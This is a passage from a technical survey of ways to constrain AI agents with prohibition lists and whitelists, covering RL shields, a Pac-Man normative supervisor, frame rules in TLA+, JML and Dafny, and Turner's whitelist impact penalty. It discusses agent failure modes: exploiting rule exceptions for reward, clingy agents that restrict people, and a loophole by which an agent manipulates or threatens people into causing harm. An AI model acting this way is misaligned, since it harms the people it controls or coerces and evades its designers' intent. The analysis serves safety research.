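The game for the tank has 602 states, and its results are easy to check by hand. Once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres if nothing flows out. From 94 litres this could bring the level to 100, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. Closing the valve can lower the level by 3 litres, which would empty a tank holding 3, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4. Well inside these limits, the learner may open or close the valve freely, provided the last change was at least three seconds ago.

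Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if the action leads out of W, which means that some sequence of events consistent with the abstraction ends in a violation whatever the agent does next. They then construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and that gives every such sequence a positive probability. A shield that allowed the action would be unsafe in that environment. The guarantee is relative to the abstraction. If the real outflow never exceeded half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, but the shield would still block it.

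The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or wait for the learner to choose and replace any unsafe choice. The list of safe actions looks like a whitelist, but nobody has to write it because the shield derives a new one at each step from a short list of prohibitions.

The experiments used two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. With a shield it never crashed and learned faster, while without one it was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded learner for the tank also reached the best policy sooner, and in *Seaquest* the shield prevented violations without changing the score. The paper names the need for a model as the main downside. A model was easy to build for these small simulations, and an exact one was available for the grid worlds.

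### The normative supervisor

A shield enforces a formula, which has no direct way to express exceptions or priorities between rules. *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. The supervisor works with an agent that is already trained. At each step, the supervisor receives the list of possible actions, removes those that are provably forbidden, and passes the rest to the agent's *policy*, the learned rule for choosing actions. The policy then picks the remaining action it rates highest.

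They tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects food pellets in a maze and avoids two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" makes the ghosts "scared" for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The main norm was a single prohibition:

vegan: F(eat(pacman, ghost))

The agent works only with positions and five actions (the four directions and stopping), so further rules must define "eating" in terms of moves. Under one rule, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within one cell of the square to the north. Since ghosts move unpredictably, the rules treat any move that could lead to eating one as a violation. A "vegetarian" version of the norm protects only the blue ghost.

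The researchers trained a "safe" policy that avoided all ghosts and a "hungry" one that had learned to eat scared ghosts. They played 100 games in each condition:

| Policy and norms | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, no supervisor | 88% | 1189 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Hungry, no supervisor | 87% | 1504 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Safe, vegan | 89% | 1193 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
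| Hungry, vegan | 92% | 1212 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hungry, vegetarian | 94% | 1414 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| Hungry, vegetarian with danger zones | 87% | 1336 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The hungry policy is the real test because breaking the norm can raise its score. Without a supervisor, it ate 1.7 ghosts per game, worth 340 points. Under the vegan norm, it ate none and its average score fell by 292 points. That is about what the ghosts were worth, so the norm did little other damage. The differences in games won are small enough to be chance.

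Sometimes every available action breaks a norm, as when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the lesser evil. For each action, it temporarily adds an obligation to perform that action, runs the logic, and computes

score = (number of norms applied) − (number of norms defeated)

It keeps the actions with the highest score and lets the policy choose among them. This always leaves the policy at least one action, but the score counts all norms equally, so breaking two trivial norms would count as worse than breaking one important norm.

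### Advantages of a prohibition list

The prohibitions in all these systems are very short. One line protects every file on a disk, four clauses cover the water tank, and a single prohibition expresses Pac-Man's vegan norm. But the tank also needs a model, and the vegan norm needs rules about what counts as eating. A whitelist for Pac-Man would need those rules too, and it would also have to list everything he may do in the maze.

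Prohibitions also carry over from one task to another. The constraint on deleting files applies whether the softbot is sorting mail or freeing disk space. Weld and Etzioni rejected engineering safe behaviour separately for each goal because a general-purpose agent has too many goals. Similarly, a shield does not depend on the learning algorithm it protects, and Neufeld and colleagues used the same vegan norm with both of their policies.

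The third advantage is that the agent can find solutions its designers did not foresee. The softbot's planner can find the plan of copying *paper.tex* to tape before deleting it, without being told to, because the constraint forbids only the loss of the file. A whitelist that permitted only deleting and compressing files would rule out using the tape. The tank example shows the same advantage for learning. To write a whitelist of valve schedules, designers would have to know in advance which ones save energy, which is what the learner is meant to find out.

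### Adding a prohibition after each failure

The obvious objection to these lists is that missing entries tend to be discovered too late, and the Pac-Man experiment includes a small example. Whenever the supervisor cannot find a compliant action, it saves a report with the state of the game. Neufeld and colleagues discovered from these reports that the vegetarian Pac-Man could get trapped at four places in the maze. In one kind of case, he ate a power pellet and the blue ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when he chose the move, so the rule about scared ghosts did not apply. The researchers then added a prohibition on entering the four danger zones when a ghost is near.

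They answer the objection by arguing that such repairs take little work. They added the new norm without retraining the agent, and violations fell from one blue ghost in 100 games to none. That difference is too small to show how well the repair works, and the average score fell by 78 points.

A shield might have made this repair unnecessary. The danger zones follow from the ban on eating blue ghosts and the way ghosts move, so a program with a model of the ghosts could have found the zones before the first game. It might even have kept Pac-Man away from power pellets, since he can eat ghosts only after a pellet scares them. But such a calculation can't reveal a prohibition that nobody has thought of, such as one to protect the vase.

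The reports have the same limitation. The supervisor writes one only when an agent violates an existing norm, so a person has to notice any harm that no norm covers. The reply is therefore convincing for Pac-Man, where the rules never change and researchers can replay hundreds of games without doing harm. It is much weaker for the softbot, whose owner may not discover the missing constraint until after losing the only copy of a thesis. Designers can reduce the risk by provoking failures in a simulation first, although a simulation contains only what its builders thought to include.

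An agent can also exploit the exceptions to a prohibition, which *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls *norm avoidance*. In its example, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except that he may eat an orange one next to him to protect himself. Since ghosts are worth points, a learning agent has a reason to walk up to orange ghosts and use the exception. Alcaraz compares this to people who adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns partly to get around the restrictions on going outside. This behaviour breaks no rule, so it will not appear in a log of violations.

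His remedy is to train the agent to estimate how likely each action is to make a norm inapplicable. The agent counts as responsible for escaping the norm if another available action was less likely to do so. Its first priority is to minimise violations, its second is to minimise disregard of norms it is responsible for escaping, and its third is to maximise reward. Pac-Man may therefore still eat an orange ghost that has come up to him. This ranking misses cases in which something other than the agent has made the norm inapplicable, but the agent could still reach its goal while complying with it. Alcaraz's fuller version covers these cases but requires the designer to mark which states achieve a goal.

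### Recent work on shields and norms

Building the model for a shield has become easier, at least in simulation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model from a grid-world environment with a single function call, so users do not have to write or read it. In one test the agent must cross slippery ground near lava, and in another it must avoid an adversary. The shield uses the probability of eventually ending up in the lava or getting caught, and the experiments compare several thresholds. Probabilities help because forbidding every action with any chance of ending in lava might leave an agent on slippery ground with no allowed action.

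Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, illustrate the same difficulty with a self-driving car. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority and only the garage is free of collision risk, the car will never leave the garage. One absolute prohibition can thus restrict an agent almost as much as a short whitelist would. To avoid this, Neufeld et al. let a large improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight deterioration on a major one.

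Their method extends the "normative restraining bolt" from *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024). The bolt deducts points during training each time the agent violates a listed norm. Rewarding compliance instead would give the agent an incentive to drag out the game, because it also complies with norms that do not currently apply and could keep collecting rewards for them. The bolt needs no model of the environment, but unlike a shield it cannot guarantee that the agent never breaks a norm.

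The 2026 study combined these penalties with neural networks and tested them in a smaller Pac-Man maze, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021. It used two standard training algorithms, DQN and PPO, and evaluated 20 policies per result, each over 10,000 games. The agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game without norms, and 0.009 (DQN) and 0.005 (PPO) with the vegan norm. Two methods published in 2025, which both need an abstract model of the game, averaged 0.06 and 0.19 with the same norm, but they trained on fewer games.

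In another test, Neufeld and colleagues added an explicit permission to eat blue ghosts. DQN agents ate 1.9 of them per game, about as many as without any norms, but PPO agents ate only 0.7. The researchers suspect that PPO had trouble using the information it received to tell the two ghosts apart. A permissive specification therefore does not guarantee that a trained agent will take the actions it permits.

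Building the norms into training also gives up the easy repairs that made the 2021 supervisor attractive. A designer who discovers a missing prohibition has to train the agent again, and training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core.

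## Program specification languages with opposite defaults

Shields and supervisors check what an agent does as it acts, while a program verifier tries to prove, before a procedure runs, that its code meets its specification. The verifier therefore needs a closure rule for every variable the specification omits. Some specification languages use the permissive default and others use the restrictive one.

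Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter (1995), in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications*, explain why a postcondition cannot supply the closure rule by itself. Like the temporal formula about the box, it constrains only the variables it contains. Suppose a bank account has a balance, an owner and a daily limit, and withdrawing an amount a has the postcondition

balance′ = balance − a

where the prime marks the value after the call. If the balance is 100 and the customer withdraws 30, the formula is true when the balance ends at 70, even if the account now belongs to somebody else.

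The author could add "owner′ = owner" and "limit′ = limit", but a bank with 20 procedures and 30 variables, where each procedure changes two variables, would need 20 × 28 = 560 such statements. Borgida and colleagues propose organising the statements by variable instead, with what they call explanation closure axioms. For each variable, the author lists the procedures that can change it:

balance′ ≠ balance → the procedure was Withdraw or Deposit

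owner′ ≠ owner → the procedure was Transfer

limit′ ≠ limit → the procedure was SetLimit

A withdrawal is not a transfer, so the owner stays the same. The bank now needs 30 axioms instead of 560, and anyone who adds a procedure has to edit only the axioms for the variables it changes. Listing the possible causes of each change can also remind the author of an effect missing from some procedure's postcondition. The axioms amount to a restrictive default, because they rule out any change without a listed cause.

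### The withdrawal in three languages

TLA+, a language designed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, describes a system by formulas over unprimed and primed variables. The withdrawal is

Withdraw(a) ≜ 0 < a ∧ a ≤ balance ∧ balance′ = balance − a

This allows the owner and the limit to take any value at all afterwards. A careful author adds

∧ UNCHANGED ⟨owner, limit⟩

which abbreviates owner′ = owner ∧ limit′ = limit.

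The Java Modeling Language (JML) adds specifications to Java programs. Its frame clause begins with the word *assignable*, and a method (Java's term for a procedure) without one gets the default *assignable \everything*. Cok, Leavens and Ulbrich (2026), in *Java Modeling Language (JML) Reference Manual*, describe the defaults for a method with no specification as sound but "too general to be useful". Any code at all satisfies them, while a caller can prove almost nothing about the result. With only the postcondition about the balance, a withdrawal that also raises the daily limit would pass the check, and a caller could not prove that even an honest withdrawal leaves the owner alone. The careful author writes

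```
requires 0 < a && a <= balance;
assignable balance;
ensures balance == \old(balance) - a;
```

The first line is the precondition, which the caller must make true, and the last is the postcondition. The middle line switches this method to the restrictive default, so everything that line does not list must stay unchanged. According to OpenJML, a JML method may not assign to an unlisted variable even if the value stays the same. A person or a program can therefore check the clause without working out any values.

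Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, uses the restrictive default. In 2013, Microsoft Research's *Dafny Quick Reference* gave the empty set as the default for an omitted frame, and the examples in the current manual follow this rule. A method that adds 10 to an existing cell declares that it modifies the cell, while one that creates a new list node and fills it in needs no declaration. If the withdrawal had no *modifies* clause, Dafny would reject it because it changes the balance.

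The obvious repair, *modifies this*, lists the whole account object and so permits changes to the owner and the limit as well. The careful author names a single field, which Dafny marks with a backquote:

```
requires 0 < a <= balance
modifies `balance
ensures balance == old(balance) - a
```

The alternative is to list the whole object and state that each of the other fields is unchanged. In the manual's example of an object with six fields, the short form needs one entry, while the alternative needs five extra statements. Array elements have no short form, so an author who wants to protect them has to write a condition covering each element.

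### Why the defaults differ

JML and Dafny each use both defaults, depending on what the author has left out:

| Language | What the author left out | Default |
|---|---|---|
| JML | What a method may change | Everything |
| JML | What a method marked "pure" may change | Nothing |
| JML | What a method may read | Everything |
| JML | Whether a method with a written specification may run forever | It may not |
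| Dafny | What a method may change | Nothing |
| Dafny | What a method may read | Everything |
| Dafny | What a function may read | Nothing |

JML's permissive default for changes makes sense because Java programs call many library methods that have no JML specification, and sometimes the verifier has no source code for them. If the verifier assumed that these methods change nothing, it could "prove" false statements about the programs that call them. A restrictive default protects callers only if something enforces it on the code they call. Dafny's verifier does this by checking the body of an ordinary method against an empty list of permitted changes, so a caller can rely on the missing clause.

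Earlier versions of JML used the restrictive default for an omitted frame clause. The current permissive default is inconvenient because, according to OpenJML's documentation, users must write a frame clause for any method that other code calls. But a forgotten clause does less damage here than a forgotten prohibition did for Weld and Etzioni's softbot. The verifier assumes that the method may modify anything, so the author notices the omission when a proof about a caller fails.

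JML risks some soundness by assuming that a method with a specification finishes unless the specification says otherwise. Cok and colleagues concede that the opposite default would be more conservative, but they chose this one because methods that never return are rare. They accept that a verifier may wrongly assume that some library method finishes. If a method has no specification at all, however, the default is that it may run forever.

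Dafny's functions and methods have different defaults for reading because they serve different purposes. Functions are mathematical definitions that authors use inside specifications, such as "this array is sorted". Suppose a program has two arrays, the first of which is known to be sorted, and changes the second. If the function for "sorted" may read only the array it checks, the verifier can prove that the first array is still sorted. If the function could read anything, any change to memory might affect its result. Authors rarely need such proofs about methods, so methods may read anything unless a clause restricts them.

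### A new field in a subclass

The restrictive default becomes brittle when somebody extends a program. In object-oriented languages such as Java, a *class* defines the fields (variables) and methods of a kind of object. A *subclass* inherits both, can add its own fields, and can *override* a method by giving it a new body. Code written for the original class may receive an object of the subclass, so an override must meet the specification it inherits.

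Suppose the bank introduces a student account with a new field for the number of free withdrawals left. Its withdrawal method deducts the money and subtracts 1 from this number, as the bank intends. The verifier rejects the method because the inherited clause is *assignable balance*. The author of the original class could not have listed the new field, because it did not exist yet.

Nor can the author of the subclass simply add a second clause. In JML, an override must obey every inherited specification whose precondition holds, whatever else its own specification allows. Even within one specification, several assignable clauses permit only what all of them list. The pair

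```
assignable balance;
assignable freeWithdrawals;
```

therefore permits no changes at all. OpenJML gives historical reasons for this rule, but also a practical one. A caller can count on what a method leaves alone without knowing which subclasses exist.

Leino (1997), in *Specifying the modification of extended state*, studies the problem in an arcade game. Each object on the screen is a *sprite* with a position (x, y) and a colour. The method *updatePosition* may change x and y, *updateColor* may change the colour, and *update*, which calls both, may change all three. The hero of the game is a subclass of sprite with a velocity (dx, dy) and an acceleration (ddx, ddy). Its version of *updatePosition* computes

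x := x + dx + ddx/2

dx := dx + ddx

and does the same for y. The physics is right, but the second line changes a variable that is not on the inherited list.

Leino rejects three repairs that people often suggested to him. The first lets a subclass refine the specification it inherits by making the postcondition more precise. This is sound but useless here, because it lets a subclass shorten the list of variables that may change, while the hero subclass needs to lengthen the list, which makes the specification less precise.

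Another suggestion is to let every method change any field that a subclass adds, which amounts to a permissive default for new fields. Leino's counterexample is a monster with an *age* field. Its drawing method checks that the age is not zero, calls *getStrength*, and then divides the strength by the age. The specification of *getStrength* permits no changes, but under this rule an implementation could still set the age to zero, so the verifier can no longer prove the division is safe.

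The third suggestion adds a clause, *also-modifies dx, dy*, to the hero's *updatePosition*, so the verifier accepts the code, but it also lets the verifier accept a program with a bug. Suppose a method for starting a new level sets dx and dy to zero and calls *update*, and its specification requires both to be zero at the end. The hero inherits *update* unchanged, with a modifies list containing only x, y and the colour, so the verifier accepts the method. When the program runs, *update* calls the hero's own *updatePosition*, and if ddx is 2, dx ends at 2. The rule lacks what Leino calls *modular soundness*, the guarantee that one can check each class without seeing its future callers and subclasses and still trust the result.

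### Data groups

Leino's solution is the *data group*, a named set of variables that a frame clause can list in place of the variables. The sprite class declares the groups *position*, which contains x and y, *color*, which contains the colour, and *attributes*, which contains the other two groups. *updatePosition* may modify *position*, and *update* may modify *attributes*. When the hero class introduces dx, it declares dx a member of *position*, so the override may change it. Like the axioms of Borgida and colleagues, this attaches the information to the variable instead of the procedure.

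To interpret a clause that lists a set m, the verifier computes its *downward closure*, down(m). This is the smallest set that contains m and satisfies the rule

if g ∈ down(m) and v is a member of g, then v ∈ down(m)

In the hero class, the closure of *attributes* includes x, y, dx, dy, ddx, ddy and the colour. The verifier also adds an artificial "residue" variable to each group to represent members that are not visible to it, including those that future subclasses may declare. This lets it check the sprite class before anyone has written the hero class.

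The verifier can now detect the bug in the new-level method. Because dx belongs to *position*, which belongs to *attributes*, *update* may change dx, so the verifier cannot conclude that dx is still zero. The monster's age is also protected, because *getStrength* still has an empty list and cannot change it. Leino supports the proposal with such examples and with a soundness proof adapted from his doctoral thesis, but he does not measure how often programmers run into the problem.

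A drawback of these groups is that callers know less about what a method leaves unchanged. Leino puts the hero's acceleration in the group *position*, although the code he shows for *updatePosition* never changes it. A caller of that method must therefore allow for a change in acceleration, unless a postcondition rules it out. In the bank example, a group called *money* could contain the balance and the number of free withdrawals. If a deposit may modify *money*, its caller has to assume that it could use up a free withdrawal.

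Data groups also cannot express one kind of constraint that Leino's earlier approach could. That approach used *abstract variables*, which exist only in specifications and whose values depend on the program's variables. Suppose the abstract variable *total* is the sum of a current account and a savings account, and a method may modify both accounts but not *total*. The method can move money between the accounts but cannot withdraw any. If *total* were a data group, it would have no value to preserve, so the same specification would allow the withdrawal.

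Programmers also have to foresee which data groups subclasses will need. Leino's sprite class declares a group *drawState* with no members, only so that subclasses can add variables for the drawing method to change. In his first version, the drawing method's list of variables it could change was empty, and a subclass that counted how often it was drawn would have failed the check. With data groups, programmers have to predict kinds of variables instead of individual ones, which is easier but can still go wrong. JML has adopted data groups, and a field joins one through an *in* clause.

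### Dynamic frames

A data group contains variables, and declarations in the program's text determine which ones. But many objects store part of their data in other objects, which they can create or replace while the program runs. If an account keeps its transaction history in a separate object, a withdrawal that adds a line to the history would break the clause *modifies this*, because it changes the history object's fields rather than the account's.

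Dafny programmers handle this with *dynamic frames*, in which the frame is itself a variable. By convention, each account has a variable *Repr* containing the set of objects that make up the account, including the account itself and its history. *Repr* is a "ghost" variable, which the verifier uses but the compiler leaves out of the finished program. The withdrawal declares *modifies Repr*, so its permission grows whenever the account adds a new component to the set.

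A caller with two accounts needs to know that a withdrawal from one cannot affect the other, which follows if their sets have no object in common. In the version that the lecture notes *Software Specification* describe, the code that creates an object promises

fresh(Repr − {this})

This means that everything in the new set, apart from the object itself, is newly created. A new account therefore cannot share a history with an old one. Methods that later enlarge the set need a similar postcondition about what they add. Writing all this by hand is tedious, so Dafny's *autocontracts* attribute inserts most of it.

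Dynamic frames separate one account from another well, but they are coarse within an account. The clause *modifies Repr* permits changes to every field of every object in the set, including the owner and the daily limit. If callers need to know that a withdrawal leaves these fields unchanged, the author has to add a postcondition for each.

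## Turner's whitelist of permitted effects

Dafny can enforce a list of permitted changes because every variable in a program has a declared name. A household robot has only camera images, so something has to divide the room into things that can change before anyone can list the changes the robot is allowed to cause. In June 2018 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, proposed a way to do this for reinforcement learning in *Worrying about the Vase*. He suggested allowing a few kinds of effect and penalizing all the rest, since nobody can list every bad thing an agent might do.

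Rohin Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #11*, thought the idea was good because it is "safe by default", meaning that forgetting to whitelist an effect only limits the agent.

### Beliefs about objects

Turner's agent divides what it observes into objects. For each object it keeps a probability distribution over classes, such as "vase", "lamp" and "shards". An effect is a shift of probability from one class to another, and the whitelist contains ordered pairs of classes, such as carrot → carrot slices. When the agent causes a shift that is not on the list, it pays a penalty proportional to the probability that moved. The penalty comes on top of the ordinary reward R for the task:

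R̄(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) − Penalty_W(s, s′)

Here s is the state before action a, s′ is the state after it, and W is the whitelist.

Turner's post describes the penalty in words, and there is more than one way to turn them into a formula. A simple one, for a single object, starts from the probability p(c) of each class c before the action and the probability p′(c) after it. Class a loses L(a) = max(p(a) − p′(a), 0), class b gains G(b) = max(p′(b) − p(b), 0), and the total lost, M, equals the total gained. If several classes lose and several gain, the numbers do not reveal which loss went to which gain, so the formula divides them in proportion:

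m(a → b) = L(a) · G(b) / M

Penalty_W = k · Σ m(a → b), over all pairs a → b not in W

The constant k sets the penalty for an unlisted change, like β in the earlier penalty formula. The full penalty is the sum over all objects.

Suppose the robot's probabilities for the vase are 0.80 for "vase", 0.10 for "lamp" and 0.10 for "shards". After the robot walks into the vase, the probabilities become 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85. The probability of "vase" has fallen by 0.75 and that of "shards" has risen by 0.75, so M = 0.75, m(vase → shards) = 0.75 and the penalty is 0.75k. In the earlier example, going round the vase lost the robot 4 points. With k = 10, the penalty for breaking the vase is 7.5 points, so the robot goes round. With k = 5, the penalty is 3.75 points, so the robot breaks the vase.

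The robot can also lose points for a permitted change if it misidentifies part of the result. Suppose it slices a carrot, and "carrot" falls from 0.90 to 0.10 while "carrot slices" rises from 0.05 to 0.70 and "peel" from 0.05 to 0.20. The whitelist includes carrot → carrot slices, so 0.65 of the shift carries no penalty. The remaining 0.15 went to "peel", so with k = 10 the robot loses 1.5 points.

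In the comments on Turner's post, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski noted that if changes in belief are penalized, the agent may do best to learn as little as possible. Suppose a half-hidden object is equally likely to be a vase or a lamp, and a closer look raises the probability of "vase" to 0.90. The look has moved 0.40 of the probability from "lamp" to "vase", so the agent loses 4 points although nothing in the room has changed. Turner had also noticed this problem. He saw it as part of the wider problem of giving agents an incentive to learn about the world, and expected the task reward to offset some of the effect.

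### Learning the list from examples

With 50 classes there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 possible entries, which is a lot to write by hand. Turner's agent instead learns the list from examples, such as videos of acceptable behaviour, and adds every change of class it sees in them. Shah at first feared that a useful whitelist would need far too many entries, and learning from demonstrations was one reason he came to think the method could scale.

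Each entry permits a change in one direction only, so the whitelist can permit saving a vase that is about to fall and still penalize breaking one. A measure that only counts how far the world has moved from its expected course penalizes both equally.

An entry learned from a video covers every object in the class, however narrow the demonstration was. A robot that has watched someone slice carrots for soup is also permitted to slice the carrots in a still-life display. Turner's example shows how a missing entry can protect against unwanted effects. A robot with a can of blue paint has to find the shortest path of blue tiles, and an ordinary learner may discover that it can paint red tiles blue. The whitelist penalizes this if red tile → blue tile is not on it. But if the videos came from a decorator, the entry is on the list and the robot can repaint the tiles without penalty.

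Turner also describes the whitelist as closed under transitivity, meaning that if a → b and b → c are permitted, so is getting from a to c. This follows from penalizing each step separately. Shah pointed out in a comment that it holds only if the agent can pass through b, which may be much harder than going straight from a to c. Turner agreed, but thought the principle was right because anyone who accepts both steps should accept their combined result over time.

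That principle fails for some pairs of harmless entries. Suppose one video shows a person dropping a coat on the floor, and the robot's classes record this as coat → heap of cloth. This is harmless because the owner can pick the coat up. Another video shows somebody cutting up an old heap of cloth, which adds heap of cloth → rags. The robot may now drop a good coat and cut it into rags without penalty, even though cutting up the coat directly would incur the full penalty. The person who approved the second entry was thinking of heaps that had never been coats, but the class "heap of cloth" does not record an object's history. Comparing each object with what it was at the start would catch this case, but it would also penalize acceptable longer chains of changes unless the list included their combined result.

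### Similar changes in a latent space

A whitelist defined over fixed object classes generalizes poorly. In Shah's example, allowing an agent to paint any tile in any of five colours takes 20 separate entries, one for each change from one colour to another, and the videos used to build the whitelist are unlikely to show them all. The agent could be allowed to assume that permitted changes are reversible, so that permission to turn a red tile blue also covers turning a blue tile red. But an agent that controls traffic lights might then treat permission to change a light from red to green as permission to change it from green to red.

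Turner's other version of the whitelist replaces classes with a *latent space*, in which a neural network represents each object as a point and similar objects should lie close together. The whitelist then contains pairs of points, the start and end of each change in the examples. For an observed change from z₁ to z₂, one possible penalty is the distance to the nearest permitted change:

Dissimilarity(z₁, z₂) = min over (z_start, z_end) in W of [d(z₁, z_start) + d(z₂, z_end)]

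where d is ordinary straight-line distance. Turner suggests picturing the permitted changes as one-way wormholes.

In an example two-dimensional space, a carrot is at (0, 0) and its slices at (4, 0), a parsnip is at (0, 1) and its slices at (4, 1), and a vase is at (0, 10) and its shards at (4, 10). The only permitted change is from carrot to carrot slices.

| Observed change | Turner's formula | Plain distance d(z₁, z₂) |
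|---|---|---|
| Carrot to slices | 0 | 4 |
| Parsnip to slices | 2 | 4 |
| Carrot slices to carrot | 8 | 4 |
| Vase to shards | 20 | 4 |
| Vase shifts slightly, to (0.1, 10) | 20.7 | 0.1 |

The parsnip's penalty is reduced because it resembles the carrot, which is the kind of generalization the latent space should provide. The last row looks like a mistake, because a barely visible shift is penalized more than breaking the vase. In the wormhole picture, the agent could also cross the space without a wormhole, which suggests using the smaller of the two columns' values as the penalty. The penalty would then be 4 for breaking the vase and 0.1 for the slight shift.

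Neither version solves Shah's problem with the tiles. If the list permits only red → blue, the original formula penalizes blue → red by twice the distance between the two colours, and the repaired version penalizes it by the full distance. Both versions treat traffic lights the same way, so the agent avoids the dangerous generalization but also misses the harmless one. Turner replied to Shah that permitting one painting job would reduce the penalty for similar ones but not remove it, and that because of the traffic lights he did not see how to expect more.

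### One hundred grid worlds

Turner tested the class-based version in 100 randomly generated grid worlds of up to 5 × 5 squares. He compared an agent that used the whitelist with a plain Q-learner, which learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. The task was to reach a goal square as quickly as possible, and the task reward included no penalty for breaking objects.

Turner drew the agent's confidence in an object's true class from a normal distribution with mean 0.8, cut off at 0 and 1, rather than using a real camera or classifier. The standard deviation σ ranged from 0 to 0.175 in steps of 0.025. Such noise can lower the probability of "vase" from 0.9 to 0.7 even though nobody has touched the vase, so he reduced the penalty according to how likely it was that noise had caused the shift.

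The Q-learner reached the goal in every level but broke more than 80 objects. At noise levels Turner calls reasonable, the whitelist agent completed every level without breaking anything. As the noise increased, it still broke almost nothing but began to fail some levels, up to 10. This is how one would want a restrictive default to fail, because the agent lost reward instead of breaking objects.

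The experiment shows that the penalty works when the agent has suitable classes from the start. It is weak evidence about rich environments, where finding the classes is much of the difficulty. The grid was only 5 × 5, and Turner described the setup as a relaxed problem with a "friendly ontology", meaning a convenient division of the world into objects. The experiment also did not compare the whitelist with a prohibition list. A simple penalty for breaking objects would presumably have protected these objects too, so the experiment does not show how much the whitelist helps with damage its designer did not foresee.

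### Clinginess and stasis

Turner's penalty depends on what happens to the vase, no matter who causes it. He called an agent *clingy* if it "not only stops itself from having certain effects, but also stops you", and acknowledged that his own agent was.

Suppose a child is about to knock over the vase, and the robot can prevent this by locking the vase in a cupboard, which takes 2 extra steps. With k = 10, the robot loses 7.5 points if the vase breaks and 2 if it locks the vase up. There is no further penalty for locking it up, because the vase is still a vase, so the robot will do it. For the same reason, it may hide the eggs from a person who wants an omelette if the whitelist has no entry for cooked eggs. In the extreme case, which Turner calls stasis, the robot puts everything that could change into protective storage before it starts its task.

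Demski considered clinginess the "most damning" of the failures Turner had listed. A safeguard should at least do no harm when added to an agent that already has the right goals, but this one would give such an agent a new reason to control other people. A powerful agent might try to limit the impact of everything in the universe.

Turner hoped that stasis would not be a problem for an agent with almost the right goals and a properly scaled penalty. The example suggests that scaling is not enough, because no value of k makes the robot both walk round the vase and leave the child alone. The first requires 0.75k to be more than 4 (k above 5.33), and the second requires it to be less than 2 (k below 2.67).

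Weld and Etzioni avoided the problem by applying their constraints only to the agent's own actions. In Turner's setting it is less clear which effects are the agent's own. In his example of a forest fire, the agent might light the fire, persuade someone else to light it, or do something trivial that leads to a fire through a long chain of accidents. If the agent could foresee every consequence, it would in each case have chosen an action that led to a fire over one that did not.

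### What would have happened anyway

A common remedy is to compare the world with the *inaction baseline*, Krakovna and colleagues' term for what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They use a sushi restaurant to show why this helps. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt. If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, and the agent removes the dish to prevent it. Under the inaction baseline, the agent receives no penalty for leaving the dish alone, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway.

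A commenter on Turner's post suggested combining the whitelist with this baseline, so that the agent would be penalized only for unlisted changes that it caused and that would not have happened by default. The post already contained a similar idea, in which each kind of change could have a quota equal to the number of times it would have occurred without the agent, and only changes above the quota would be penalized. For example, if the child would have broken one vase, the first broken vase would incur no penalty.

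A quota protects the child's freedom but not necessarily the vases. The robot could save the vase that the child was about to break and then walk through a different one, since only one vase would still be broken in total. Attaching the quota to a particular vase would be safer, but the robot would have to tell the vases apart.

The deeper problem Turner saw is that people respond to what an agent does. Suppose the robot moves the vase to a side table, and the vase's owner then decides that she never liked it and smashes it. The inaction baseline penalizes the robot for her decision, because she would have left the vase where it was if the robot had done nothing. The baseline accounts for what she would have done without the robot's action, but she should also be free to respond to that action.

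### Turner's follow-up on clinginess

Two weeks after the first post, Turner published a proposal for separating the agent's effects from other people's. It assumes the agent can identify everyone else involved and perfectly predict their choices and the results of its own actions.

If the agent acts once and then does nothing, the calculation simply subtracts the effects that would occur without the action from those that occur with it. If the agent acts repeatedly, people may change their behaviour after watching it, so the comparison should have the agent do nothing while people behave as if they had seen it carry out its plan. This works only if the agent's earlier actions do not alter what people are able to do later. In Turner's example, a person can break a vase only because the agent has pushed it towards him. The comparison leaves out the push, so the vase survives there, and the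 agent is again penalised for the person's choice.

For each action in the plan, Turner's final version has the agent simulate what happens if it takes the action and what happens if it stops just before, and note the effects that occur only if it acts. The agent is penalized for those that also occur in the real outcome at the same time step. The second condition is necessary because a plan may include pushing a vase off a table and catching it. Stopping after the push would break the vase, but the full plan does not, so there is no penalty. In the example with the person, pushing the vase did not break it by itself, and the agent is not penalized for what the person then chose to do.

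This removes the clinginess but creates a loophole. If the agent is never penalized for what other people do, it can get them to cause the damage, for instance by threatening them. Turner doubted that the loophole was just a flaw in his formula. An agent responsible for everything that follows from its actions has a reason to restrict other people, while an agent not responsible for their choices has a reason to manipulate them. A designer could try to penalize manipulation but would need to distinguish forcing a person to break a vase from doing something after which the person decides to break it. Turner knew of no way to do this without value judgments about acceptable influence, and the work left him slightly more pessimistic.

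Turner's final version restricts the effects that the agent causes itself but permits those that pass through another person's decision. This rule suits a vacuum cleaner, which cannot persuade anyone, but it is much riskier for an agent that talks to people.

### Changes that the classes miss

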